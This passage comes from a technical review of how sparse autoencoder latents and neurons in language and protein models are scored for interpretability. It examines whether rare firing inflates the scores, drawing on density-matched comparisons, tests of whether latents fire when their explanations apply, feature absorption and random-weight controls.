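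| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Only in harder versions for two models | No | Not by design | Measured and compared with accuracy |
| Colin and colleagues, 2024 | No | Partly, by matching categories | Partly, by matching categories | Unmatched |
| Colin and colleagues, 2026 | Within the new image | No | Only other parts of the same image | Very dense latents excluded |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | No | No | No | Random samples, unmatched |

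None of these studies was designed to test how density affects people's ratings of language-model latents. The 2023 vision study compared sparseness with human accuracy, but for channels, and in a task with right and wrong answers. If raters give extra credit to latents that fire on a single word, that preference would account for part of the latents' lead over neurons in comparisons based on lists of top tokens.

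## Does the advantage remain when firing rates are compared or matched?

Most comparisons of latents with neurons compare units that fire rarely with units that fire often, so the effect of density is mixed up with the other differences between them. Some studies reduce this problem by measuring how scores vary with density within a single dictionary, where all the latents come from the same training run. Others make neurons fire about as rarely as latents before scoring both. When researchers did this to the neurons of two large language models, the latents kept most of their lead. But density partly depends on how many things a unit responds to, so matching density does not always make the comparison fair.

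### Rare and frequent latents in one dictionary

Cunningham and colleagues found only weak links between a latent's score and its skew and kurtosis, which are indirect signs of rarity. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* examines firing frequency directly. In this protein model, each residue (one amino acid in the chain) is the equivalent of a token. The SAE has 2,048 latents, of which 256 are active on each residue, so its mean density is 12.5%, more than fifty times that of the smaller Gemma 2 dictionary.

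The researchers scored latents with an intruder test, which doesn't require a written explanation of what each latent detects. A language model saw four stretches of protein on which a latent fires and one chosen for a different latent, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A latent counted as interpretable if the model was right at least half the time.

Their first experiment shows how matching can hide a difference. To test whether latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained are easier to interpret, they compared the most and least stable latents, matched on how often they fire. They found no difference, because matching had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was crisply interpretable. They then tested 141 latents from a less active band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. There, 9 of the 17 stable latents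 passed, compared with 8 of the other 124.

This suggests that very frequent latents are harder to interpret, at least for this judge. But the evidence is thin, because the paper mentions the high-frequency band in one sentence, without scores, and 88% of the latents in the less active band also failed.

The judge also relied heavily on which amino acids were highlighted. A simple rule that used nothing else was right 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than the language model, at 34.3%. Of the 25 latents that fire mostly on one amino acid, 14 passed, compared with 3 of the other 116. A latent that fires on more than a fifth of residues can't be in the group of 25, because even leucine, the most common amino acid, makes up only about a tenth of all residues.

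Such a latent might instead follow a common structure, like the coiled stretches called helices, and the judge would probably miss this. When the intruder's highlighted residues were mostly the same amino acid as those in the genuine examples, the judge was right only 15% of the time, no better than guessing. Low scores in the high-frequency band could therefore mean that the latents have no clear meaning, or that the test detects only narrow meanings.

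Another measure from the Boltz-1 study suggests that some common properties have latents. For each annotated property, the researchers used F1 to find the best-matching latent in each layer. The best latents averaged 0.84 for amino acids, 0.67 for structural classes such as helices, and 0.21 for functional annotations such as binding sites. Structural classes are very common, since three of them cover the whole protein, yet latents match them far better than they match most functional sites. F1 on ordinary data gives rare units no advantage, and here the best matches were not for the rarest properties. The low scores for functional sites may partly reflect missing annotations or stray firings, which lower F1 more when a property is rare.

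### What dense latents respond to

Language-model SAEs also have dense latents. Researchers have reported them in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, and some have trained JumpReLU SAEs with added penalties to remove them. Sun and colleagues argue that removing them is often a mistake. They define a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens, and mainly study JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

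Researchers tested whether dense latents are an accident of training by erasing the directions of one SAE's dense latents from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When they instead erased the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents. The model's activations therefore seem to contain dense signals, which an SAE has to represent somehow to reconstruct the activations.

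Dense latents usually come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Since a latent's activation can't be negative, the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Each latent in the pair is then active on a large share of tokens.

Some of these quantities are simple to describe. Sun and colleagues found latents that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. Others, in the last layer, promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One for the letter R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A related latent for words beginning with "br" fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and 91 of its top 100 tokens begin with B. The team selected latents for which this share was at least 90%, so the two figures are weak evidence about whether frequent or rare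 latents are purer. The R latent does show that a latent can fire very often and still have an effect that can be described in one sentence.

Standard scoring would probably miss much of this. Paulo and colleagues give their explainer model 32-token passages, which can't show that a latent depends on a token's position in a 1,024-token text. A latent that promotes words beginning with R is also hard to explain from the text before those words. Part of the difference in scores between rare and dense latents may therefore arise because dense latents score too low, rather than because rare ones score too high.

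Even when an explanation can be tested on ordinary text, the same score can mean different things at different firing rates. In early layers, Sun and colleagues tried to predict whether a latent fires from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For many dense latents, the AUC was about 0.8. A predictor with that AUC could catch 80% of the tokens on which a latent fires and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. Its precision would then be 63% for a latent that fires on 30% of tokens, but only 0.4% for one that fires on 0.1%.

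Other dense latents, found in the middle layers, have a function but no fixed meaning, as they seem to follow whatever a text is currently about. In one text, a pair of these latents separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. The team strengthened one latent or the other while the model was writing, then asked a language model to judge which latent's examples the output resembled. It judged 2% to 5% of cases unclear for the 11 most responsive pairs when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. An explanation of such a latent wouldn't hold on new text, so a low interpretability score would be correct.

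Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents. About 40% of the dense latents in layer 25 lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on the next token. Their activations on text are hard to interpret, although one pair closely tracks the model's uncertainty. The team also suspects that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

Leaving dense latents out would barely change a dictionary's average score because there are so few of them. In layer 25, the 21 dense letter latents make up 20% of all dense latents, so about 105 of the roughly 16,000 latents are dense. But each dense latent fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so together they contribute at least 10 to the L0, a substantial part of the latents active on an average token.

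### A benchmark that rewards sparsity

Comparing whole dictionaries is a cruder way to relate scores to density. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs without using a language model as a judge. It uses 5,000 pairs of stories that GPT-4.1 wrote. The stories in each pair share a subject but describe opposites, such as an extremely powerful computer and a device that can't add two numbers.

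For each story, the benchmark averages every latent's activation over all tokens. The contrastive score is the largest difference in any latent's average between the two stories. The independence score adds each latent's two averages and takes the largest difference between any latent's total and its mean across the whole dataset. The final score is the sum of these two scores minus 0.25 times a term called "sparsity".

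The benchmark's "sparsity" penalty appears to lower the scores of dictionaries that are more active, not those that fire rarely. Gulko and colleagues never define "sparsity", but they report that the dictionaries with the most latents have the lowest values, and that lower values go with higher interpretability. This fits a measure of activity such as L0, which is high when many latents are active.

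Subtracting the term raised CE-Bench's rank correlation with SAEBench's interpretability scores from 0.55 to 0.71. So less active dictionaries tend to score higher on SAEBench than the story comparisons alone would predict. Their latents may be easier to understand, but SAEBench scores explanations by how well a language model can use them to classify passages, and this test penalizes over-broad explanations of rare latents too little. If that raised the SAEBench scores, subtracting the term built the same bias into CE-Bench. Either way, CE-Bench scores can't be used to show that sparse dictionaries are more interpretable, because they already include a bonus for sparsity.

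### Neurons cut down to their strongest activations

Testing neurons the same way as latents requires passages in which the neurons are silent, and a dense unit has almost none. If firings were independent, a unit with a density of 0.001 would be silent throughout 97% of 32-token passages. The figure falls to 3% at a density of 0.1 and to one passage in 90,000 at 0.3. Real firings cluster, so a dense unit would have more silent passages, but they would hardly be a representative sample of text. Many neurons in recent models are almost never exactly zero, so "silent" has no natural meaning for them.

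The problem also affects dense latents. In the Boltz-1 study, the latent under test fired at least once in 5.8% of the supposed intruders, mostly when the latent was very dense. For one latent, this happened in 22 of 24 trials. Removing these trials hardly changed the average accuracy, but such intruders would be a serious problem in a test where all the units are as dense as neurons.

Researchers therefore have to set a cut-off below which a neuron counts as silent. Paulo and colleagues kept only the k most active neurons on each token, with k = 32 or k = 256, and treated the rest as zero. They scored the remaining activations with fuzzing and detection. Each layer of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in its main hidden layer. If the cut-off was applied to these neurons, each is active on an average of 0.22% of tokens for k = 32 and 1.8% for k = 256. The 16,000-latent SAEs for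 Gemma have L0 values of about 32 to 69, depending on the layer, so each latent is active on an average of 0.2% to 0.4% of tokens. With k = 32, the neurons are therefore about as rarely active as these latents, or slightly rarer.

| Units | Approximate mean density | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons, top 256 | 1.8% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma neurons, top 32 | 0.22% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
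| Gemma latents, 16,000 per dictionary | 0.2–0.4% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma latents, 131,000 per dictionary | 0.02–0.05% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama neurons, top 256 | 1.8% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama neurons, top 32 | 0.22% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama latents, 262,000 per dictionary | Probably far below 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Paulo and colleagues conclude that latents are much more interpretable than neurons, even when the neurons are made sparse. At about the same mean density, the Gemma latents scored 0.11 higher than the neurons on both tests. A neuron at the 75th percentile scored 0.70 on fuzzing, below the median latent. The Llama neurons did worse, scoring no better than the latents of a randomly initialised SAE, which had medians of 0.55 and 0.54.

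The two values of k give a rough idea of how much rarity matters. Lowering k from 256 to 32 made the Gemma neurons fire an eighth as often and reduced the latents' lead from 0.14 to 0.11 on fuzzing and from 0.13 to 0.11 on detection. The lead shrank by about a fifth on fuzzing and a sixth on detection, although rounding could change these fractions noticeably. The comparison has no scores for neurons without a cutoff, so the effect of the first and largest reduction in density is unknown.

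The small gain on detection also implies that the neurons' explanations fail mainly in ways other than being too broad, such as missing many of the firings. If firings were independent, a neuron with a density of 1.8% would fire somewhere in 44% of 32-token passages, and one with a density of 0.22% in 7%. If the explanations covered all the passages on which a neuron fires and an equal number of others, detection should have risen from 0.61 to 0.96. Clustered firings would make the expected rise smaller, but still much larger than the observed 0.02. Testing on random silent passages hides excess breadth, but it does little to raise the score of an explanation that doesn't fit the firings.

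By the same calculation, inflation could explain more of the difference between the two sizes of Gemma dictionary. Going from 16,000 to 131,000 latents also makes the units about eight times rarer, and detection rises by 0.04. If all the explanations were twice too broad, the lower firing rate alone would raise detection by about 0.03, so nearly all of the difference on detection could be inflation. But fuzzing also rises, by 0.03, and leniency on random passages can't explain that rise because fuzzing's wrong marks are in passages where the latent does fire.

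The cut-off may also have made the test harder for neurons. A neuron that ranks 33rd on a token counts as silent there, even if its activation is nearly as strong as on tokens where it ranks 32nd. Setting k = 256 keeps eight times as many firings as k = 32. If firings were independent, about 40% of the passages that count as silent at k = 32 would contain one of these extra, weaker firings. An explanation that correctly describes what the neuron responds to would produce false alarms on those passages, because the cut-off had removed the response. Whether a neuron makes the top 32 also depends on how active the other neurons are, which an explanation of that neuron alone can't predict.

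TopK SAEs are trained with the same rule, so the encoder can learn to make a latent clearly more active than the other latents when its pattern is present. Neurons had no such training, so the result seems to show that latents beat neurons made sparse only after training.

### Neurons trained to fire rarely

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) removed that disadvantage by training the language model itself with sparse neurons. The five-layer model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and a top-k rule allows only eight to be active on each token, so the average neuron is active on 0.1% of tokens.

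They compared it with three dense models that had no such rule. For 100 random neurons from each model, GPT-4o-mini described the text that activates the neuron most strongly, then used the description to classify 20 examples, ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
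| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The dense model of the same width shows that extra neurons alone don't produce the high score. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gain to sparsity, and they are very likely right, since the models share a training set and random seed. But sparse training could raise the score by giving neurons clearer meanings or by making the test easier, and this comparison doesn't separate the two.

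Balanced tests could produce a gap of this size even if the explanations were equally good. Suppose every explanation covers twice as many examples as its neuron fires on, and other mistakes lower each neuron's score by another 0.12. A neuron that fires in 3% of the examples available for the test would then score about 0.86, and one that fires in 30% would score about 0.67. These are almost exactly the reported scores. The assumptions are arbitrary, so the match isn't evidence that inflation caused the gap, but the test doesn't rule it out.

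Ten silent examples are also very few for checking whether an explanation is too broad. If a neuron fires in 0.1% of all examples and its explanation covers 5%, the explanation would still produce no false alarms in those ten about 60% of the time. The ten active examples are a weak check on recall as well, because the team sampled them in proportion to activation strength, which leaves out most weak firings.

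Other evidence suggests that the neurons really are simpler. The team looked at 20 random neurons from the sparse model at several levels of activation and found a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs, another to the moral at the end of a story, and a third to loud noises. If the judgments are right, 20 out of 20 implies with 95% confidence that at least 86% of all the neurons have a recognisable theme. However, the researchers made these judgments themselves, and looking only at text that activates a neuron can't show how often the same theme appears when the neuron doesn't fire.

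Small groups of neurons can also account for individual predictions. For the start of a story about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability that the model gives to "eat". Across 15 other prompts, the median was 12. This test measures the neurons' causal effects rather than how well descriptions fit them, so over-broad explanations don't affect it. But rare firing makes small groups easier to find, because at most 40 neurons are active on any token across the five layers.

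Neurons trained to be sparse scored 0.866 with a density of 0.1%, while Gemma neurons made sparse after training had a median detection score of 0.59 with a density of about 0.2%. The models and tests differ too much to trust the size of this gap, and children's stories are much easier to describe than web text. Still, the Gemma neurons' low score suggests that low density is not enough to earn a high score on a balanced test.

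A second experiment helps explain why the timing matters. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy what one of the sparse layers does, then measured how strongly each dense neuron responds when each sparse neuron is active. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its response from about 150 sparse neurons. The four sparse neurons that most influenced one dense neuron had nothing in common. For example, one promotes words for body parts and another promotes expressions of time.

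Removing the weak activations of a neuron with several meanings doesn't separate those meanings. Bricken and colleagues described a neuron that responds to Korean text and three unrelated things. If all four produce equally strong activations, a high threshold leaves a unit that fires rarely but still responds to all four. If Korean text produces the strongest activations, the threshold can leave a unit that fires only on Korean and scores well, although the neuron in the model still responds to the other three.

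The model also uses the activations that the threshold removes. If a neuron's values followed a bell curve around zero, the top 0.22% would account for only about 2% of the sum of its squared activations. Real neurons often have heavier tails, so the share may be larger, but a score for the thresholded neuron could still reflect only a small part of what the neuron does.

Training a unit to be less active doesn't guarantee that it has a single meaning either. Korznikov and colleagues point to SoLU, an earlier activation function designed to make neurons less active. Its inventors warned that lower activity can hide a neuron's extra meanings without removing them.

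### Why equal density can hide a real advantage

The dense copy of the sparse layer also shows why units with many meanings tend to fire often. A neuron that responded to 150 unrelated things, each present on 0.1% of tokens, would be active on about 14% of tokens. Its mixture of meanings would both raise its firing rate and make it hard to explain.

Suppose a model contains only concepts of this kind, and an SAE finds one latent for each. A researcher who insists on equal density could look for latents that fire on 14% of tokens, but would find only failed latents that mix many concepts. If the researcher instead looked for neurons that fire on 0.1% of tokens, they would find only the few that happen to follow a single concept. Latents and neurons would score about the same in both comparisons, even though a typical latent in this model has one meaning and a typical neuron has 150.

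Density is a mediator here, because having fewer meanings makes a unit fire less often, and firing less often can raise its score. Holding density fixed removes this inflation, but it can also leave out most of the units that make latents better than neurons. The first experiment on Boltz-1 failed in a related way, because matching on frequency left latents that were nearly all hard to interpret and hid a difference that was clear elsewhere in the dictionary.

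If the latents' lead had disappeared at equal density, it could have been an artefact of rarity or a real advantage that matching had removed. The lead on Gemma remained, which is more informative because a difference between units of equal density can't come from density alone. But the match was only approximate. Paulo and colleagues controlled the average number of active neurons, so a few neurons with large activations could take up many of the 32 places while most others fire much more rarely than the average.

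Equally rare units can also differ in how closely they follow the model's own computation. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer of their sparse model, giving each 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself. They compared each neuron's output direction with that of the closest latent. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

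## Do high-scoring latents fire whenever their explanation applies?

If balanced tests let over-broad explanations of rare latents pass, many high-scoring latents should fail to fire on text that fits their explanations. Researchers can check this by writing or collecting such text and measuring a latent's sensitivity, the share of these texts on which it fires. Sensitivity equals the explanation's precision if the texts are a fair sample of everything the explanation covers. If the citation latent fires on 15 of 100 passages of legal prose, the explanation "legal text" has a precision of 0.15.

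This test is no easier for rare latents than for common ones. Every text is meant to fit the explanation, so a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens gets as many useful trials as one that fires once in 100. Texts that don't fit do little harm if they occur at a fixed rate. If they make up a tenth of the test, sensitivity falls by about a tenth, however often the latent fires.

The measure favors dense units. If firings were independent, a unit active on 30% of tokens would fire at least once in 99.9% of 20-token texts, regardless of their content. High sensitivity means little for such a unit unless it fires much less often on unrelated text.

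### Neurons with high scores

Neurons have the problem too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one into a sentence. Mean precision was 0.64, as mentioned earlier. To measure recall, the researchers searched a corpus for text that activates each neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it. Recall was only 0.50, and mean F1 was 0.56. Explanations paired with neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so the real ones did carry information.

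In the paper's examples, the neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within the group, F1 correlated at −0.1 with the simulation score. All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which would weaken any correlation, but a very high score evidently gave no extra assurance of a high F1.

According to the paper, the high scores come from the same small-sample problem that affects rare latents. For example, a neuron might fire on "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, five random excerpts will miss the error 99.5% of the time. The error is missed because the wrongly covered text is rare, so units other than SAE latents can also get inflated scores.

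### Writing new text from an explanation

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *SAGE* on latents from three language models, with ten latents from each of four layers per model. GPT-5 explained each latent from its top examples on Neuronpedia, and a language model then wrote new text to fit the explanation. A text counted as a success if it brought the latent to at least half its maximum activation.

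Averaged over the 12 layers, the standard explanations succeeded at producing activating text 30% of the time, with a range from 9% to 75%. Their accuracy at predicting activations on held-out text varied less, from 0.52 to 0.70. In Gemma 2 2B, success at producing activating text fell from 75% in layer 3 to 28% in layer 23, while predictive accuracy fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. Requiring half the maximum activation is strict, and many of the failed texts may have activated the latent weakly. Even so, the standard predictive score was a poor indicator of these failures.

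Han and colleagues then let GPT-5 test its explanations over several rounds. In each round, it wrote sentences, received the latent's real activations on them and revised the explanation. The success rate rose from 30% to 59%. One latent was originally explained as firing on English negative contractions ending in "n't", but the tests showed that it fired specifically on "can't" and did not fire on "won't" or "don't".

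A better explainer helps even without this feedback. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from several models on latents from six layers. Text written from Neuronpedia's default explanations, which GPT-4o-mini generated, succeeded 27% of the time on average. The figure was 43% with explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 49% with those by a model that the researchers had trained to prefer explanations whose text activates the latent. For one latent, the default explanation was about code and web development, and the HTML advice written from it did not activate the latent. The trained model's explanation was about the programming language Dart, and the text written from it activated the latent strongly.

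This kind of training could reward explanations that are too narrow. An explanation that names one phrase on which a latent always fires would get a perfect score, even if it missed most of the latent's other firings. Han and colleagues' revisions probably did more than narrow the explanations, because average predictive accuracy also rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

### Testing latents without an explanation

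When a latent doesn't fire on text written from its explanation, either the explanation is wrong or the latent is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to test for unreliability alone by leaving the explanation out. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages in which a latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and asked for new passages that shared their traits. They measured sensitivity as the share of ten new passages on which the latent fired at all. In early trials, they had also put an automatically generated description of the latent in the prompt, but the new passages were then less likely to activate it, and they attribute this to descriptions that were too general.

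The main test used a dictionary of about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 met the test's criteria, and most of these had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages that resembled their own examples, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

Bad test passages could have caused these failures, so human annotators compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

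Rarer latents were very slightly more sensitive than frequent ones, with a correlation of −0.06 between sensitivity and firing frequency. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Latents in larger dictionaries tend to fire less often, but the decline remained when Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents to give every dictionary the same distribution of firing frequencies.

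But these results leave out most latents. A latent needed 15 examples from 2 million tokens, which excludes any that fire on fewer than about one token in 130,000. It also had to keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after the researchers cut them to ten tokens on either side of the active one. In dictionaries with a million latents, 79% of the latents that reached this second check failed it. Latents that depend on longer context are therefore mostly missing, and we can infer little about them from the 6%.

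An average sensitivity of about 0.86 is still far above the 30% success rate for text written from standard explanations. The size of the gap is not meaningful, because the models, the selection of latents and the strictness of the tests all differ. But together with the gains from better explanations, the gap suggests that much of the failure to fire is due to the explanations.

### Feature absorption

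Some latents have gaps that rewording their explanations would not fix. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in one Gemma 2 2B dictionary that detects words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead.

The model still represents that "short" starts with S. The "short" latent's direction has a component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the main latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", and the effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S component from the latent. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed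 part of the general latent's function.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents would need a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions, rescaled to length 1, would reconstruct the input equally well with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. If the specific feature always comes with the general one, training can lower the penalty by merging them this way.

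Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. One general feature was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the specific feature appeared only alongside the general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing on inputs containing both, so it fired on 20% of inputs instead of 25%.

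Absorption therefore makes a latent fire less often than its label suggests and lowers the label's precision by the same proportion. In the toy model, the latent loses a fifth of its firings, and the label's precision falls from 1 to 0.8. If specific latents absorbed half of a concept found in 1% of passages, the label's precision would fall to 0.5, but its balanced accuracy would drop by only about 0.0025. Sparse training can directly inflate scores in this way, because it creates gaps in a latent's firing that barely lower its score on the usual test.

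Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, and rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure understates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main latents don't fire at all and a single other latent dominates. *SAEBench* (2025) includes a similar measure and describes the latents that absorption produces as "gerrymandered".

Allowing more latents to fire reduces the gaps but causes more false firings. In dictionaries with a low L0, the first-letter latents seldom fired on the wrong letter but missed many words with the right one. In dictionaries with a high L0, the reverse was true. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports the same trade-off on artificial data where the true features are known. Its best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting these features, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the same activations.

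Latents can also fail to fire when no specific latent has replaced them. In a synthetic experiment, *Beyond a Bag of Features* found that some latents that fired for a feature on its own stopped firing when the input combined it with another. The effect was mild, but it means a test on simple sentences may overstate how reliably a latent fires in richer text.

### Competition for a fixed number of places

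In a TopK SAE, a latent can also stop firing because other latents have higher activations, even if its concept is still present. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this by paraphrasing texts and checking whether latents active on the original were still active on the paraphrase. They trained SAEs of three widths on layer 8 of GPT-2, using three values of k for each width.

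For rare latents, which they define as active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Quadrupling the SAE width changed average sensitivity by less than 0.02. The SAEs reconstructed the model's activations better as k increased over this range, so someone choosing k by reconstruction error would pick SAEs whose rare latents are less sensitive.

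Crowding near the cut-off seems to be the cause. At k = 128, the last latent above the cut-off and the first below it were almost tied on 54% of inputs, compared with 10% at k = 32. Small changes in wording can then reorder them. For example, one rare latent ranked 128th on the original text and 155th on a paraphrase. Active latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6%.

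Latents active on at least half of all inputs fired much more reliably, with sensitivities above 0.95. But these latents would also fire on at least half of a set of unrelated texts, so their high frequency alone explains part of their advantage over rare latents. The effect of k on the rare latents is stronger evidence because the latents being compared fall in the same frequency range.

By contrast, Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rose as more latents were active. Their largest dictionaries gave each latent its own threshold, so whether a latent fired didn't depend on how it ranked against the others, but the trend also appeared, less clearly, across other types of SAE. Differences between the tests may explain more of the conflict. Tian and colleagues started mainly from each latent's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation, and raising k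 adds weak ones that are easily lost.

A paraphrase can also remove what a latent detects. For example, a latent for the word "short" shouldn't fire when the paraphrase says "brief". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may respond to specific wording in this way, so a latent with a sensitivity of 0.5 isn't necessarily wrong on half of the paraphrases.

### Is the latent at fault, or its explanation?

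A defender of SAEs can extend this point to most of the results above. A latent that doesn't fire where its label applies may respond to a narrower concept than the label states. The "can't" latent, for example, looks perfectly interpretable once its label is corrected.

Broad topics may also be spread over several latents. In a July 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search 160,000 text snippets for topics that Anthropic had earlier associated with particular latents of Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire on most of the snippets that best fit their topics. For example, a passage about proteins that block the growth of axons received the top rating for neuroscience but did not activate the brain-science latent. The team found other latents that covered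 some of the missed text, including one that fires near the word "brain", but could not account for all of it this way. A fourth latent, for the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare for the search to find enough examples.

The finer concept may be less interesting than the label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that fire much more on written-out reasoning than on other text, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the latents represent reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these latents responded when the team inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. For others, a language model could paraphrase the reasoning so that the latent stopped firing even though the meaning stayed the same. None of the latents met the team's criteria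 for tracking reasoning, though these were strict. Some might be accurately described as responding to words like "wait" and "but", which would be a much smaller discovery than a latent that represents reasoning.

Absorption is harder to defend as a finer concept. "Words that start with S, except 'short' and various others" can describe a latent correctly, but the exceptions depend on which other latents the SAE happened to learn, so nobody would arrive at that category by studying language.

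Whether the explanation is too broad or the latent misses cases makes no difference to judging the scores. If a latent is explained as firing on "n't" contractions but fires only on "can't", a high score for that explanation is too high, even though a corrected explanation might deserve the same score. The distinction matters more when comparing latents with neurons. If better explanations fixed the mismatch for most latents but few neurons, latents would keep their advantage under a stricter test. Han and colleagues and He and colleagues refined explanations only for latents, so their results can't show whether this would happen.

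They also didn't report results by density, so it is unclear whether explanations of rare latents are broader than those of common ones. Gao and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that rare latents can have precise explanations. They described latents of GPT-2 small with short token patterns, which take little enough compute to check for both precision and recall. Apart from the very dense latents that were trivial to describe, latents were generally easiest to capture in dictionaries with more latents and fewer active at once. But token patterns can express far less than English sentences, and an explainer writing in English has many more ways to be too broad.

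## Do random models and random dictionaries score as well?

Testing an explanation on fresh text can reveal that it is too broad, but not how much of the latent's score comes from firing rarely. Researchers have tested this more directly by keeping the sparsity and removing some of the learning. They have trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and have fixed parts of an SAE at random values while training the rest on a normal model. If rare firing were enough for a high score, latents from any equally sparse dictionary should score well.

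### Shuffled weights and single-token latents

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Shuffling keeps the individual weights but destroys their learned arrangement. The shuffled model's latents had a higher median automated score than the trained model's.

These latents fell into two clusters. Some fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The team counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top activation interval. The shuffled model had more of these latents than the trained model, and its single-token latents fired on the same token even at their weakest activations, which made them trivial to score. The other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the team could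 not find interpretations that made much sense. These latents scored about as badly as neurons, and worse than the trained model's latents that were not single-token.

Both clusters came from the same dictionary, trained with the same sparsity penalty, so sparse training did not guarantee a high score. But the paper does not compare how often the latents in each cluster fired, and the uninterpretable ones may have fired more often.

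Other tests favoured the trained model. People rated its latents higher, partly because the rubric gives points for sensible effects on the output, and random weights produce none. Claude was also asked to predict which output tokens a latent promotes, and its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50% for the shuffled one, no better than guessing.

### Random versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on several layers of a trained model, three random versions of it and a control.

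The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. The table compares the versions and gives fuzzing results for the largest model.

| Version | What is random | Same embedding each time a token appears? | Fuzzing score | Variety of tokens that activate a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Yes | High | Grows in later layers |
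| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All other weights | Yes | Close to trained | Low |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | All weights | Yes | Close to trained | Low |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | Yes | Close to trained | Low |
| Control | A new embedding at every token | No | Near chance | High |

For the re-randomised versions, the team drew new weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. The control kept the trained weights but replaced every input embedding with new random noise, so the word "record" entered the model as a different vector each time.

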